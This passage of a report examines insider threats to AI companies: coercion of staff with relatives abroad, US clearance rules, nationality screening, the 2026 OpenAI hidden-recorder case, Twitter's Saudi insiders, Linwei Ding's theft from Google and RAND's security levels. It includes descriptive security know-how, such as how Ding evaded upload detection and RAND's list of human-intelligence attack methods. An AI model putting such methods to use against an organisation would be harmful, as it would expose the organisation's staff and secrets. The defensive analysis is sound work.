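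An employer can limit what such a traveller could hand over by suspending their access to sensitive systems during the trip and providing a phone and laptop with nothing important on them. The traveller can then truthfully say that they cannot open the files. These measures do not protect what the traveller remembers, such as algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems). The employer and traveller can also agree beforehand whom to call if officials stop the traveller from leaving.

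China also restricts travel by some of its own AI specialists. Press reports in early 2025 said that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would disclose information or that American authorities would detain them as bargaining chips. Other reports said that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had to hand over their passports. These reports relied on unnamed sources and concerned particular groups, so they don't establish a general ban on foreign travel by Chinese AI researchers.

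### How far the duty to assist reaches

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law creates a duty to support state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that support. Lawyers disagree about how much this duty requires and whether it applies outside China.

In 2018, lawyers retained by the Chinese technology company Huawei told American regulators that Chinese law did not oblige the company to plant back doors in its equipment and did not apply to its foreign subsidiaries. The text of China's National Intelligence Law gives this narrow reading some support. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights, and Article 7 sets no penalty for refusing to help. However, Article 28 punishes people who obstruct intelligence work with up to 15 days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution.

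The text also supports the broader reading. Article 7 has no exception for citizens living abroad, and Article 10 lets the agencies operate outside China. The law does not define "support" precisely, and an official could treat a refusal as obstruction. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, made a more practical objection to the opinion of Huawei's lawyers. He argued that the wording matters little when someone who receives an unlawful demand has no independent court where they can resist it.

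Clarke's point matters more for someone with relatives in China. A security officer who visits an engineer's mother can frighten the family whether or not Article 7 covers the engineer. Even if a court had read the article narrowly, that would do little to reassure them.

The law is also a poor guide to which employees are exposed. Chinese citizens who settle abroad and take another nationality automatically lose their Chinese one. Tang became an American citizen in July 2018, so on an ordinary reading he owed no duty as a Chinese citizen for most of the time he worked for the MSS, though his relatives on the mainland still owed one. An employer that screened for Chinese citizenship because of the law would have missed Tang and excluded Chinese citizens with no close family left in China.

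### What Directive 4 counts as leverage

Security Executive Agent Directive 4 contains the thirteen guidelines that US agencies use to decide who may hold a clearance. The Director of National Intelligence issued it in 2016, and it took effect in 2017. Three of the guidelines deal most directly with leverage.

| Guideline | What raises concern | What can reduce the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | Relatives, friends, property or business abroad that create a heightened risk of pressure | A low chance of having to choose between the relative and the United States; deep American ties; prompt reporting of contacts and threats |
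| Personal conduct | Concealing conduct that could damage the person's standing if it became known | Correcting a false or missing answer before investigators confront the person; steps that remove the vulnerability |
| Financial considerations | Debts that the person can't or won't pay | Causes outside the person's control, together with responsible action; counselling; genuine efforts to repay |

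Disclosure counts in an applicant's favour because a foreign intelligence service gains little by threatening to reveal what the spouse and the security office already know. The directive also forbids officials to draw an adverse inference from sexual orientation alone.

A relative abroad can still be used to pressure an applicant after the applicant has disclosed the relationship. The foreign-influence guideline therefore directs officials to consider which country the relative is in, whether that country targets Americans to obtain secrets, what the relative does and how close the relative and applicant are. Officials also judge whether the applicant's loyalties in the United States are strong enough that the applicant would resolve any conflict in its favour.

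Applicants carry much of the burden of proof. Officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, and the US Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance. A contractor's employee who receives an unfavourable preliminary decision can take the case to an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. The losing side can go to an appeal board, which looks for errors and accepts no new evidence. The board has held that applying the foreign-influence guideline is not a judgement on an applicant's patriotism, because people may act unpredictably when a choice affects their family.

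Two invented applicants show how a judge might use the guideline. Both are naturalised American engineers who phone their retired parents in Chengdu every week. One has lived in the United States for 22 years, has an American husband and children, and named every relative on her application. She also reported a cousin who had asked odd questions about her work. The other arrived six years ago and did not list his brother, who works at a Chinese defence institute.

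A judge could reasonably grant the woman a clearance, although China's record of spying on the United States would weigh heavily against her. The judge would probably refuse the man, and could do so for a deliberate omission alone. But a Chinese security officer can reach both sets of parents equally easily. Under the rules, the two engineers differ mainly in how each is expected to respond to pressure.

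Tang's case shows how uncertain that prediction is. He had gone to prison for opposing the Chinese government, risked his life to escape it and protested against it for years. Few applicants could offer stronger evidence of their loyalties. One case can't show how often such evidence misleads, but it is a good reason to limit what even a trusted person can do alone.

### Directive 3 and the risk of reporting

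Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which also took effect in 2017, sets out what clearance holders must report. They generally need approval before private foreign travel. They must report contact with anyone they know or suspect to be working for a foreign intelligence service, and continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection or personal obligation. They must also report attempts to obtain protected information through blackmail, coercion or enticement.

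That last duty concerns stolen information more than manipulated results. Suppose a businessman tells an analyst that her father's pension in China depends on her softening a report, but doesn't ask for any secrets. The directive would clearly require her to report him if she suspected that an intelligence service had sent him, but otherwise it is less clear whether she must. An organisation that wants to protect the integrity of its output should therefore also require staff to report pressure to alter a finding, a vote or a product, whoever applies it.

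Reporting can be risky for the employee. For example, two officials might visit a cleared engineer's mother and ask about his job. Directive 3 requires him to report the visit if he suspects they are intelligence officers, and Directive 4 counts a prompt report in his favour. But the visit also shows that a foreign service has found his family and may be willing to use them. He could lose his clearance over a danger that his employer knows about only because he reported it. If he stays silent to protect his career, the service can also pressure him by threatening to reveal that he broke the reporting rules.

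An employer can make it safer for staff to report an approach by promising, in writing and in advance, that nobody will lose their job or pay for reporting one promptly. The employer may still need to take the person off sensitive work, but the promise is more credible if that move is temporary, has a fixed review date and doesn't harm the person's later prospects.

The report should go to someone outside the employee's line of management. Vassall couldn't imagine confiding in his ambassador, and an engineer may feel the same about the head of his laboratory. Very few people should know about the report, because the relatives may suffer if the foreign service learns of it. For the same reason, the employer should not suddenly exclude the employee from meetings without giving colleagues an ordinary explanation.

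Some people will come forward only after they have handed something over. An employer can't promise them immunity from prosecution, but it can promise that an early admission will count for more than a late one, and that it will tell the authorities they came forward voluntarily.

Support for these measures comes from a few cases and from reasoning about how the threat works. The British secretary in Moscow who reported Mikhailski, and the embassy employees whose governments hurried them home, came to no known harm from the service that had targeted them, but as far as the accounts show, their close relatives were not in Soviet territory. A company can offer an employee with parents in China a lawyer, paid leave and an introduction to the FBI, but it can't guarantee the parents' safety.

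### Foreign relatives and base rates

There are strong reasons to examine foreign ties. Of the Americans arrested for espionage, 39% had foreign relatives. Herbig found that threats against relatives in Eastern Europe were one of the two most common forms of coercion. An employer can also ask about relatives before hiring, but it may never discover a secret that could be used for blackmail. Restricting an employee's access may also protect their family, because a foreign intelligence service has less reason to threaten the parents of someone who knows nothing useful.

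But the 39% figure covers only people already arrested. To judge whether people with foreign relatives are more likely to become spies, an employer also needs to know what share of all cleared people have such relatives. If the share is 25%, roughly the proportion of Americans who are immigrants or have an immigrant parent, then people with foreign relatives were about twice as likely as others to be arrested for espionage. If it is 15%, they were between three and four times as likely. If it is about 40%, there was no difference.

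Even the higher estimates imply that any one person with foreign relatives is very unlikely to spy. Herbig counted 209 American spies over 69 years, or about three a year. If 39% of them had foreign relatives, that is slightly more than one a year. Roughly four million people have been eligible for access to classified information in recent years. If a quarter of them had foreign relatives, a rule excluding all such people would have barred about a million to stop one known spy a year. If the authorities caught only one spy in ten, the rule would still have excluded about 80,000 people for each spy it stopped.

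This calculation is rough because the number of clearances has changed since 1947 and some of Herbig's offenders had no clearance. The risk is also much higher for someone with a brother in Chinese intelligence than for the average person with a cousin in Canada. That difference is a reason to ask about particular relationships, as Directive 4 does, rather than rely on a broad category such as "foreign relatives".

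Arrest figures can also reflect where investigators look. In 2014 federal agents arrested a Chinese-born hydrologist at the US National Weather Service. While visiting her parents, she had met a former classmate, by then a senior Chinese official, who asked how the United States paid for dam repairs. She later sent him links to public web pages. Prosecutors dropped all charges in 2015, and in 2022 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $1.8 million.

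Such cases make people less willing to speak to a security office. An employee who mentions an official's question may hope for advice, but the hydrologist's experience suggests she could be investigated. Fear also affects where researchers choose to work. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, and 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. The true share could be lower, because an advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped with the survey and scientists who were worried may have been more likely to respond.

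### Screening by nationality at AI companies

Broad exclusions would especially harm AI companies. About 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to figures collected in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Among researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, 38% had earned their first degree in China. If American companies turned such people away, many would work for competitors, including some in China, where the state could approach them more easily.

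In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two new models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and also shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June. The episode shows how quickly a nationality rule can take experienced people off their work, including those who might be checking a model for faults.

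A separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began when the company refused to allow certain military uses of Claude. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises the four-page memorandum that contained the government's whole rationale. The government's reasons were the company's restrictions on use, its conduct in negotiations, its public statements and the possibility that it might tamper with its models. The summary does not mention the nationality of Anthropic's employees. The judge found the designation unlawful, but a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's petitions in a parallel case that September, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two rulings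 therefore offer little guidance on screening foreign staff.

Just Security proposes screening people according to their access and their actual contacts. Most employees would need only basic checks. A company would look more closely at those who query unreleased models or run tests for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and most closely at the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards. The proposal borrows from American arms-export rules, under which companies can ask about regular travel to particular countries, continuing contact with their officials and financial ties. Nationality alone is not decisive.

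This is better than a ban because it focuses on the people a foreign service would gain most from pressuring. Licensing rules would still keep some Chinese nationals out of certain work, since companies may need a licence before sharing controlled technology with them, and American policy is to refuse licences for military technical data. Contacts are also an imperfect measure of leverage. An engineer may rarely phone his mother because he fears for her, and a form that counts calls would make him look less vulnerable to pressure than he is.

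Companies face legal limits on such checks too. California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, requires employers that commission certain background investigations to tell applicants what the investigations cover and offer them a copy of the report. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the person it concerns. Under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, federal agencies may help AI companies with vetting. The government could then keep sensitive intelligence to itself and send the company only a recommendation.

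An engineer who loses access because of a secret recommendation can't correct a mistake in it, such as a confusion between two people with the same name. Applicants for a government clearance, by contrast, normally receive written reasons and can answer them. A company that relies on secret advice could give the employee as much of the reason as the government allows and have someone independent review the rest. Employees who expect a fair hearing are also more likely to report a visit to their parents.

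## The hidden recorder at OpenAI, 2026

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room used by executives. He is a Saudi citizen and legal US resident, and he has pleaded not guilty. No threat against him appears in the charge or in press reports of later court filings, so on present evidence this is not a case of coercion. However, public accounts of the case show in unusual detail how an AI company found a hidden device, identified a suspect and dealt with him while he was still on its staff.

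### From discovery to bail

According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the engineer joined the company in July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder concealed in toilet paper in a USB port on the back of a television. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The room had no camera, so OpenAI added one. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the camera filmed the engineer checking behind the television on 5 October, when the recorder was no longer there.

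OpenAI dismissed him on 9 October, and the FBI arrested him the same day. He faces one count of using or "endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Because the charge covers an attempt, prosecutors do not have to prove that the recorder captured a conversation. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

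On 19 October a judge refused to release the engineer, finding a "significant" risk that he would not return to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount, and the judge said this looked like a blank cheque. The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

On 24 November the same judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. The engineer was to pay half, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027, according to a Bot Mutiny report of 27 November 2026, citing CNBC.

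### The Saudi connections

Prosecutors' main argument for detention was the engineer's ties to Saudi Arabia. They said he was often in touch with a member of the royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project there. CNBC reported that he was a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm that also lists a prince as a partner. It is unclear from the reports whether the prince is the same royal who tried to recruit him, and nobody has accused the prince of anything.

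The two sides also disagree about the family's travel. The engineer, his wife and their infant son had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and after his arrest his wife and son left without him. Prosecutors say that the Saudi government paid for the wife's and son's original tickets, and that a Saudi military officer booked them another flight when the airline cancelled the first. The defence replies that the officer is the wife's brother-in-law, and that she left because of a visa problem and plans to come back, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Wall Street Journal's coverage. The officer may well be both a relative and a servant of the Saudi state. The family tie would make his help less suspicious, but it would not explain the government's alleged payment for the earlier tickets.

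In November, prosecutors added that they had found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about what "may be trade secrets". Some concerned customers, AI safety and a briefing for a foreign government, according to Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), a machine-written Swedish summary of American press reports. Prosecutors also say that he photographed confidential files and uploaded files to Dropbox, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

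A recorder installed on about 28 September could not have captured meetings from earlier in the month, and the published reports do not explain who recorded those meetings or how. If the prosecutors' dates are right, either someone used another device or the engineer recorded meetings he attended. Whether he took part matters legally because the federal wiretap statute generally lets a participant record a conversation, while California usually requires everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential.

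The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete. The two positions are compatible, and a recording may contain a trade secret without showing what its maker planned to do with it.

At the bail hearing, the judge said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The judge was describing the evidence before the court in November. The hearing was about whether the engineer should wait for trial in jail, so the ruling does not settle whether he is guilty or whether anyone was directing him.

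Prosecutors have left the motive open. In October they wrote that he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both. They did not mention a threat, and nobody has alleged that Saudi officials pressured his relatives. We can infer little from his own silence about threats, because a defendant who denies the charge can hardly argue that someone forced him to commit the offence.

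### How OpenAI found the recorder

OpenAI has a technical surveillance countermeasures team, which searches for hidden devices. The company told Forlini (2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*) that the team found the recorder while sweeping the room. No published account describes an earlier alert from a camera, access log or colleague. Other records became useful only after the physical search, which gave investigators a room and an approximate date to check.

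*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the office recorded the engineer near the room on ten days in September. ABC News puts the number at about half a dozen. On 28 September he was there from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m., and someone compiled the recorder's built-in software that day. Only executives and their assistants could book the room. But being near a meeting room is weak evidence against someone who works in the building, and no camera filmed anyone installing the device.

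An internal AI assistant had also recorded the engineer's questions. According to the FBI, about six weeks before the chatbot exchanges described below, the engineer asked it which rooms held six or more people and where executives and outside partners usually met. When Gioino asked OpenAI whether anyone had noticed these queries before the sweep, the company did not immediately answer.

The queries alone would have been hard to act on. If 2% of a company's 5,000 employees asked about meeting rooms in a month, an alert on such questions would produce 100 names, nearly all of them people planning meetings. An alert that also required repeated visits to a restricted area, with no meeting there in the person's calendar, would give a much shorter list. But the company would have to watch its staff more closely, which could make them less willing to trust the security office with a problem.

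The FBI also examined a chatbot account linked to the engineer's wife, whom prosecutors have not charged. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used it to get help building and encrypting an audio recorder. The FBI connects the engineer to these exchanges because they mention his own chatbot account and because the two accounts shared identifiers and internet addresses. Shared addresses are common in a household and don't show who was typing, though a jury may still find the evidence persuasive.

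The video from 5 October is harder to explain innocently, since few people have a reason to look behind a television in a room they are not allowed to use. According to court papers, he left a bag in a printer room the same day. Security staff found his wallet, his identification and a second recording board inside, and removed the board. After collecting the bag, he wrote to the company with a list of items he said had been stolen. The list, as Gioino quotes it, includes cash, sunglasses and headphones but not the board.

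OpenAI says it used its own AI models to understand the recorder and identify the employee who had planted it. The models may have saved investigators time, but the company has an interest in advertising them. OpenAI also called the device sophisticated and designed to evade detection, though the hardware was a thumb-sized board that anyone can buy. The company's examiners copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any files, so the card doesn't show whether the recorder ever captured a conversation.

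OpenAI waited until 9 October to dismiss the engineer to avoid disrupting the FBI's investigation. In the meantime, it says, it placed him on leave, suspended his network access, took his work equipment and closed parts of the office to him. Forlini calls the engineer's visit to the room on 5 October a continued breakdown in security, which may be unfair. It isn't clear from the published accounts which restrictions were in force by then. The recorder was gone and a camera was running, so letting him into the room carried little risk and produced some of the best evidence in the case. The greater risk was that he could plant a second device elsewhere in the building. OpenAI has said it has evidence that he planned to install more, according to Techkoll.

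The sweep team found the device within two days of its installation. But if prosecutors are right about the recordings from earlier in September, conversations had been leaking for weeks before the team searched that room.

The case also shows a limit of screening staff according to their access, as Just Security proposes. The engineer worked on a product for building AI agents and had no authority to attend executive meetings, so a company using that approach might have given him fairly light checks. His alleged method depended on being able to walk around the building. Booking rules don't stop someone from entering an empty room. A door that opened only to the badges of named staff would have made the room much harder to enter and recorded each attempt.

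Such a door could also help an employee under threat, much as suspended access helps a traveller. If a foreign official ordered an engineer to plant a recorder, the engineer could truthfully answer that his badge doesn't open the room.

### Why a recorded conversation can matter as much as a stolen file

In its October statement, OpenAI said it had no indications "at this time" that the engineer had inappropriately accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not cover what people said in the room where the recorder was hidden. According to the complaint, executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. OpenAI also made the statement six weeks before the reports of photographed files and uploads to Dropbox.

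Conversations can reveal things that nobody writes down, including algorithmic insights short enough to say in a minute. Suppose a laboratory has tried four ways of making training cheaper and three have failed. Its files describe all four in similar detail, but in a meeting the head of research says which three the team has dropped and why. A competitor who hears this can skip months of experiments.

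Companies also have fewer ways to notice that a conversation has leaked. A server can record who opened a file and block a large download, but speech leaves no such record, and nothing goes missing when it leaks.

A recording can also help someone pressure staff later. It may reveal which manager is angry about a lost promotion, who is short of money and whose approval a release needs. It could let a coercer hear what a threatened reviewer argued before a group decision, so the reviewer could no longer pretend to have obeyed. An organisation that wants to protect the integrity of its output therefore has a reason to search its meeting rooms, even those where nobody discusses technical secrets.

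Recordings have drawbacks for a thief, though. They can be muffled, most of what people say in meetings is of little use, and plans go out of date. A thief with enough computing power can use stolen model weights as a working system, but has to understand a stolen conversation and then build something from it. AI transcription has made it much easier to search hundreds of hours of talk for the few useful minutes, but the thief still needs the expertise to act on them.

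### Saudi recruitment at Twitter, 2014–2015

Saudi Arabia has recruited an insider at an American technology company before, and in that case prosecutors proved in court that he was paid. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. In late 2014 he met a Saudi official, who gave him a luxury watch. According to *SCOTUS* (2026), a note for American defence lawyers that draws on the Supreme Court's opinion, Abouammo passed the official confidential information about Saudi dissidents who posted on the platform, and the official wired him $300,000 in exchange.

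A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent and of other offences, including falsifying an invoice to make a payment look like a consulting fee. An appeals court upheld that conviction in December 2024, according to Epstein Becker Green, an American law firm. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that prosecutors should have charged him over the invoice in Seattle, where he had made it at his home, rather than in California, where the investigators were based, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) explains. The court sent the case back to the appeals court. The ruling concerned where the government could try him for the false invoice, not whether he had sold information.

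Prosecutors also charged a second Twitter employee, an engineer, whom they accuse of looking up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015 for the same Saudi official. He has never stood trial. According to the criminal complaint, his managers confronted him in December 2015, took his laptop and had him escorted out of the building. He flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter the next day. Confronting him cut off his access at once but warned him. OpenAI delayed its suspect's dismissal, which avoided giving a warning but risked further access. The FBI arrested that suspect three days before the suspect's flight.

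Abouammo was a compromised insider who acted for money, and there is no threat to him in the court's account. But the information he sold could help the Saudi government threaten other people. It can use the email address or telephone number behind an anonymous account to find the dissident who writes it, and then the dissident's relatives in Riyadh. A company that considers only which of its own secrets a foreign service might want could overlook this kind of user data.

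The Twitter case makes it reasonable to investigate whether the OpenAI engineer had a Saudi sponsor, but it is not evidence that he did. Prosecutors could show a jury where Abouammo's money came from and what he gave in return. Nobody has publicly shown either in the OpenAI case.

### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole files for his own gain. From May 2022 he copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models, and uploaded them to a personal account. Soon after he began copying them, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He later founded his own AI company in China while still employed by Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.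 Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up to 10.

The espionage verdict does not mean that Chinese intelligence recruited Ding. The offence requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, and someone working mainly for himself can meet that test. In his application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, Ding offered to help China build better computing infrastructure. A promise to listen sympathetically to staff under pressure would probably not have stopped him, because he was trying to build a business and nobody was coercing him.

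Google took far longer than OpenAI to understand what was happening, although it had better records of Ding's activity than OpenAI had of its conference room. Ding copied text into a notes program on his work laptop and uploaded it from there, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google worked out what he had done only in December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his network history and found the uploads, some more than 18 months old.

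Google's entrance records had also been misleading. According to the indictment, they showed Ding's badge in use at an American office on days when he was in China, because he had asked a colleague to scan it for him. Video from the entrance showed the colleague doing it. The colleague may have thought of it as a small favour.

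## RAND's security levels and what AI companies promise against insiders

Whether Google and OpenAI did enough to protect themselves depends on which insiders an AI developer should be able to withstand. RAND has given the most detailed answer so far. It ranks attackers from amateurs to the strongest states and lists the defences a company would probably need against each.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the ranking, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies and two who specialised in insider threats. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the ranking to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems.

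Model weights and algorithmic insights need different protection. The weights of a leading model can fill a terabyte or more, and a company can keep them on a few guarded servers. An algorithmic insight may be a few lines of code, and many employees need it for their work. A stolen insight takes more work to use than stolen weights, but the thief can apply it to every later model.

### Five levels of attacker

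RAND defines each level by the people, time and money available for one operation.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with some security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Up to $1 million |
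| 4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 specialists, for a year, with state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The strongest states on top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, for years, with infrastructure built up over decades | Up to $1 billion |

The five security levels match these attackers, so a company at security level 3 can probably stop attackers at level 3 and below. RAND is more cautious about level 5, describing a level 5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach that level, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

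Despite the budget involved, RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 Level 4 operations a year, so an AI company could face one without being among a state's highest priorities.

### Human intelligence among the 44 methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar hacking: running unauthorised code, abusing passwords and other credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are human intelligence, access to data or networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and attacks specific to AI systems.

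RAND published its list in July 2026, about ten weeks before OpenAI found the recorder. The list includes 38 of the methods from the 2024 report and adds six, mostly because people can speak an insight aloud or see it on a screen. One addition is surveillance from inside a building, including hidden audio devices in conference rooms.

The human intelligence category has seven methods:

- bribes and cooperation: paying or persuading an employee to help
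- extortion: threatening an employee with physical, legal or financial harm
- seduction: using a romantic or sexual relationship to get continuing access to information
- candidate placement: preparing an agent to win a sensitive job
- organisational leverage: using investments, grants or legal ties to push the whole organisation into giving access
- former employees: obtaining what people still know after they leave
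- elicitation: drawing out secrets in a conversation that seems innocent

RAND's account of extortion includes attackers using an employee's small first breach as leverage, as in the case of the Pentagon analyst Gregg Bergersen. Attackers can also lie about who they are. For instance, an employee who wants companies to be more open about AI may think they are helping a campaigner. Security staff therefore need to hear about odd requests even when nothing suggests that a foreign government is involved.

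Checks on employees do little against organisational leverage. An investor might promote a partnership with another institution, whose staff then get legitimate access. No employee has to be frightened or dishonest, and the access logs would show only authorised users. The 2024 benchmark for level 4 therefore includes vetting investors and others in positions of influence.

Candidates placed by an intelligence service are hard to catch because background checks screen for past trouble, and a well-prepared agent may have none. Many organisations also use similar hiring criteria, so the service can train someone before it has chosen a target.

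### How the experts scored the methods

Twenty experts took part in the 2026 study, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They judged, yes or no, whether each method was feasible and whether a company could counter it. The researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5, then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find security levels that looked too weak or too strong.

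The participants considered human intelligence highly feasible for every level of attacker, even amateurs, and workshop members consistently called it the most important threat. This is useful professional opinion, but it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. A method would score high if 16 of 20 experts answered yes because they thought it barely possible, even if none of them thought it likely. Only three participants specialised in human intelligence and one in AI research.

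Readers also can't check how extortion compared with the other methods, because the appendix that the report cites for the full scores is about compartmentalisation. The report's examples of methods open to every attacker include former employees but not extortion.

The 2024 study defined its scores more precisely, as the estimated chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. The experts still disagreed widely about human intelligence operations, much more than about ordinary hacking.

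### What the personnel measures change

A measure can protect against a coerced insider by weakening the leverage over them, limiting their access, or reducing the damage if they give in. The table shows which of these protections, if any, each of the main personnel measures in the two reports offers.

| Level | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confidentiality agreements that cover algorithmic insights | Deterrence only |
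| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with those who need it | Access |
| 2 | Security training and protected reporting of concerns | Leverage, if staff trust the promise |
| 2 | Ending access promptly when someone leaves | Access |
| 3 | Background checks | Access |
| 3 | Monitoring for unusual behaviour, and random spot checks | Damage |
| 3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people | Access and damage |
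| 4 | Disclosure of relationships that create a risk of coercion | Leverage or access, depending on the response |
| 4 | Approval of foreign travel | Leverage |
| 4 | Surveillance of staff movements and communications | Damage |
| 4 | Marked copies and searches at the exit | Damage |
| 5 | Government clearance or an equivalent | Access |
| 5 | Travel bans and housing on site | Leverage |
| 5 | A single top-level compartment per person | Access and damage |

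Level 1 gives almost no protection to an employee under threat. A confidentiality agreement may help the coercer after a first breach, because the employee then has a broken contract to hide.

RAND's 2024 report explicitly leaves insiders out of the level 2 threat model, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Protected reporting could help a threatened employee at level 2 come forward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it as a way to raise security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without reprisal. A company would still need to say that this protection covers employees who report their own compromising contact.

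Level 3 is the first at which RAND expects a company to withstand insiders. The 2024 benchmark calls for an insider-threat programme, a standing effort to prevent, notice and investigate harm by a company's own people. It also calls for the company to check every employee's background, to train staff to report suspicious behaviour and, every six months, to rescreen those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that, in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

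Colleagues may notice less in a coerced insider than in one acting out of greed, who might ask about other people's projects or spend more than they earn. A frightened employee can look merely tired or unhappy, and a manager who responds only with suspicion may miss the chance to help.

The 2024 benchmark also limits how many people can handle weights. At most 100 people may run their own code on them with limits on the output, at most 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may copy them. In one example, each approved researcher can take out one gigabyte of results a month, so one person would need more than 80 years to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND advises assuming that a thief might need only a tenth of the data or less. Copying a tenth would take about eight years.

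Such a limit protects the company whatever the insider's motive, but it does not protect an insight short enough to state in a sentence. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put so much effort into limiting what each person knows.

Level 4 includes rules about employees' private lives. Staff need approval to travel abroad, and those with the most sensitive knowledge must disclose relationships that could expose them to coercion. Security teams combine building-entry records with information about travel, unusual meetings and the content of communications. People in powerful roles must take holidays so that whoever covers for them can notice anything wrong.

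The travel rule weakens a coercer's leverage most, because it can keep staff out of territory that the coercer's government controls. But relatives who live there remain within that government's reach, and a researcher who can no longer visit an ill parent may be more open to an offer like the one Tang accepted.

At level 5, employees may have to live on or next to the site, and they can't work on insights remotely. Access is limited to people within one national clearance system, which in practice also screens by nationality. The 2024 benchmark adds personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material. These steps make it much harder to approach or attack an employee, but they don't protect the employee's relatives abroad.

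### Compartmentalisation at an invented AI company

Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that each person knows only the part they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it the central principle for protecting insights. In their example, one team at an imaginary company has found a training recipe that greatly reduces the computing power a model needs. Dr Chen, on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data.

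With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, Dr Chen asks her manager, and the other team's leader gives her only a summary. At level 3, each team's work has a code name and a list of authorised people. Someone on the recipe team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first transfer between those teams.

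Level 4 adds separate encryption keys for each team, approval by two people and a hidden mark in Dr Chen's copy that would identify it if it leaked. By level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrator, and a security officer checks the reply before staff carry it over on removable media.

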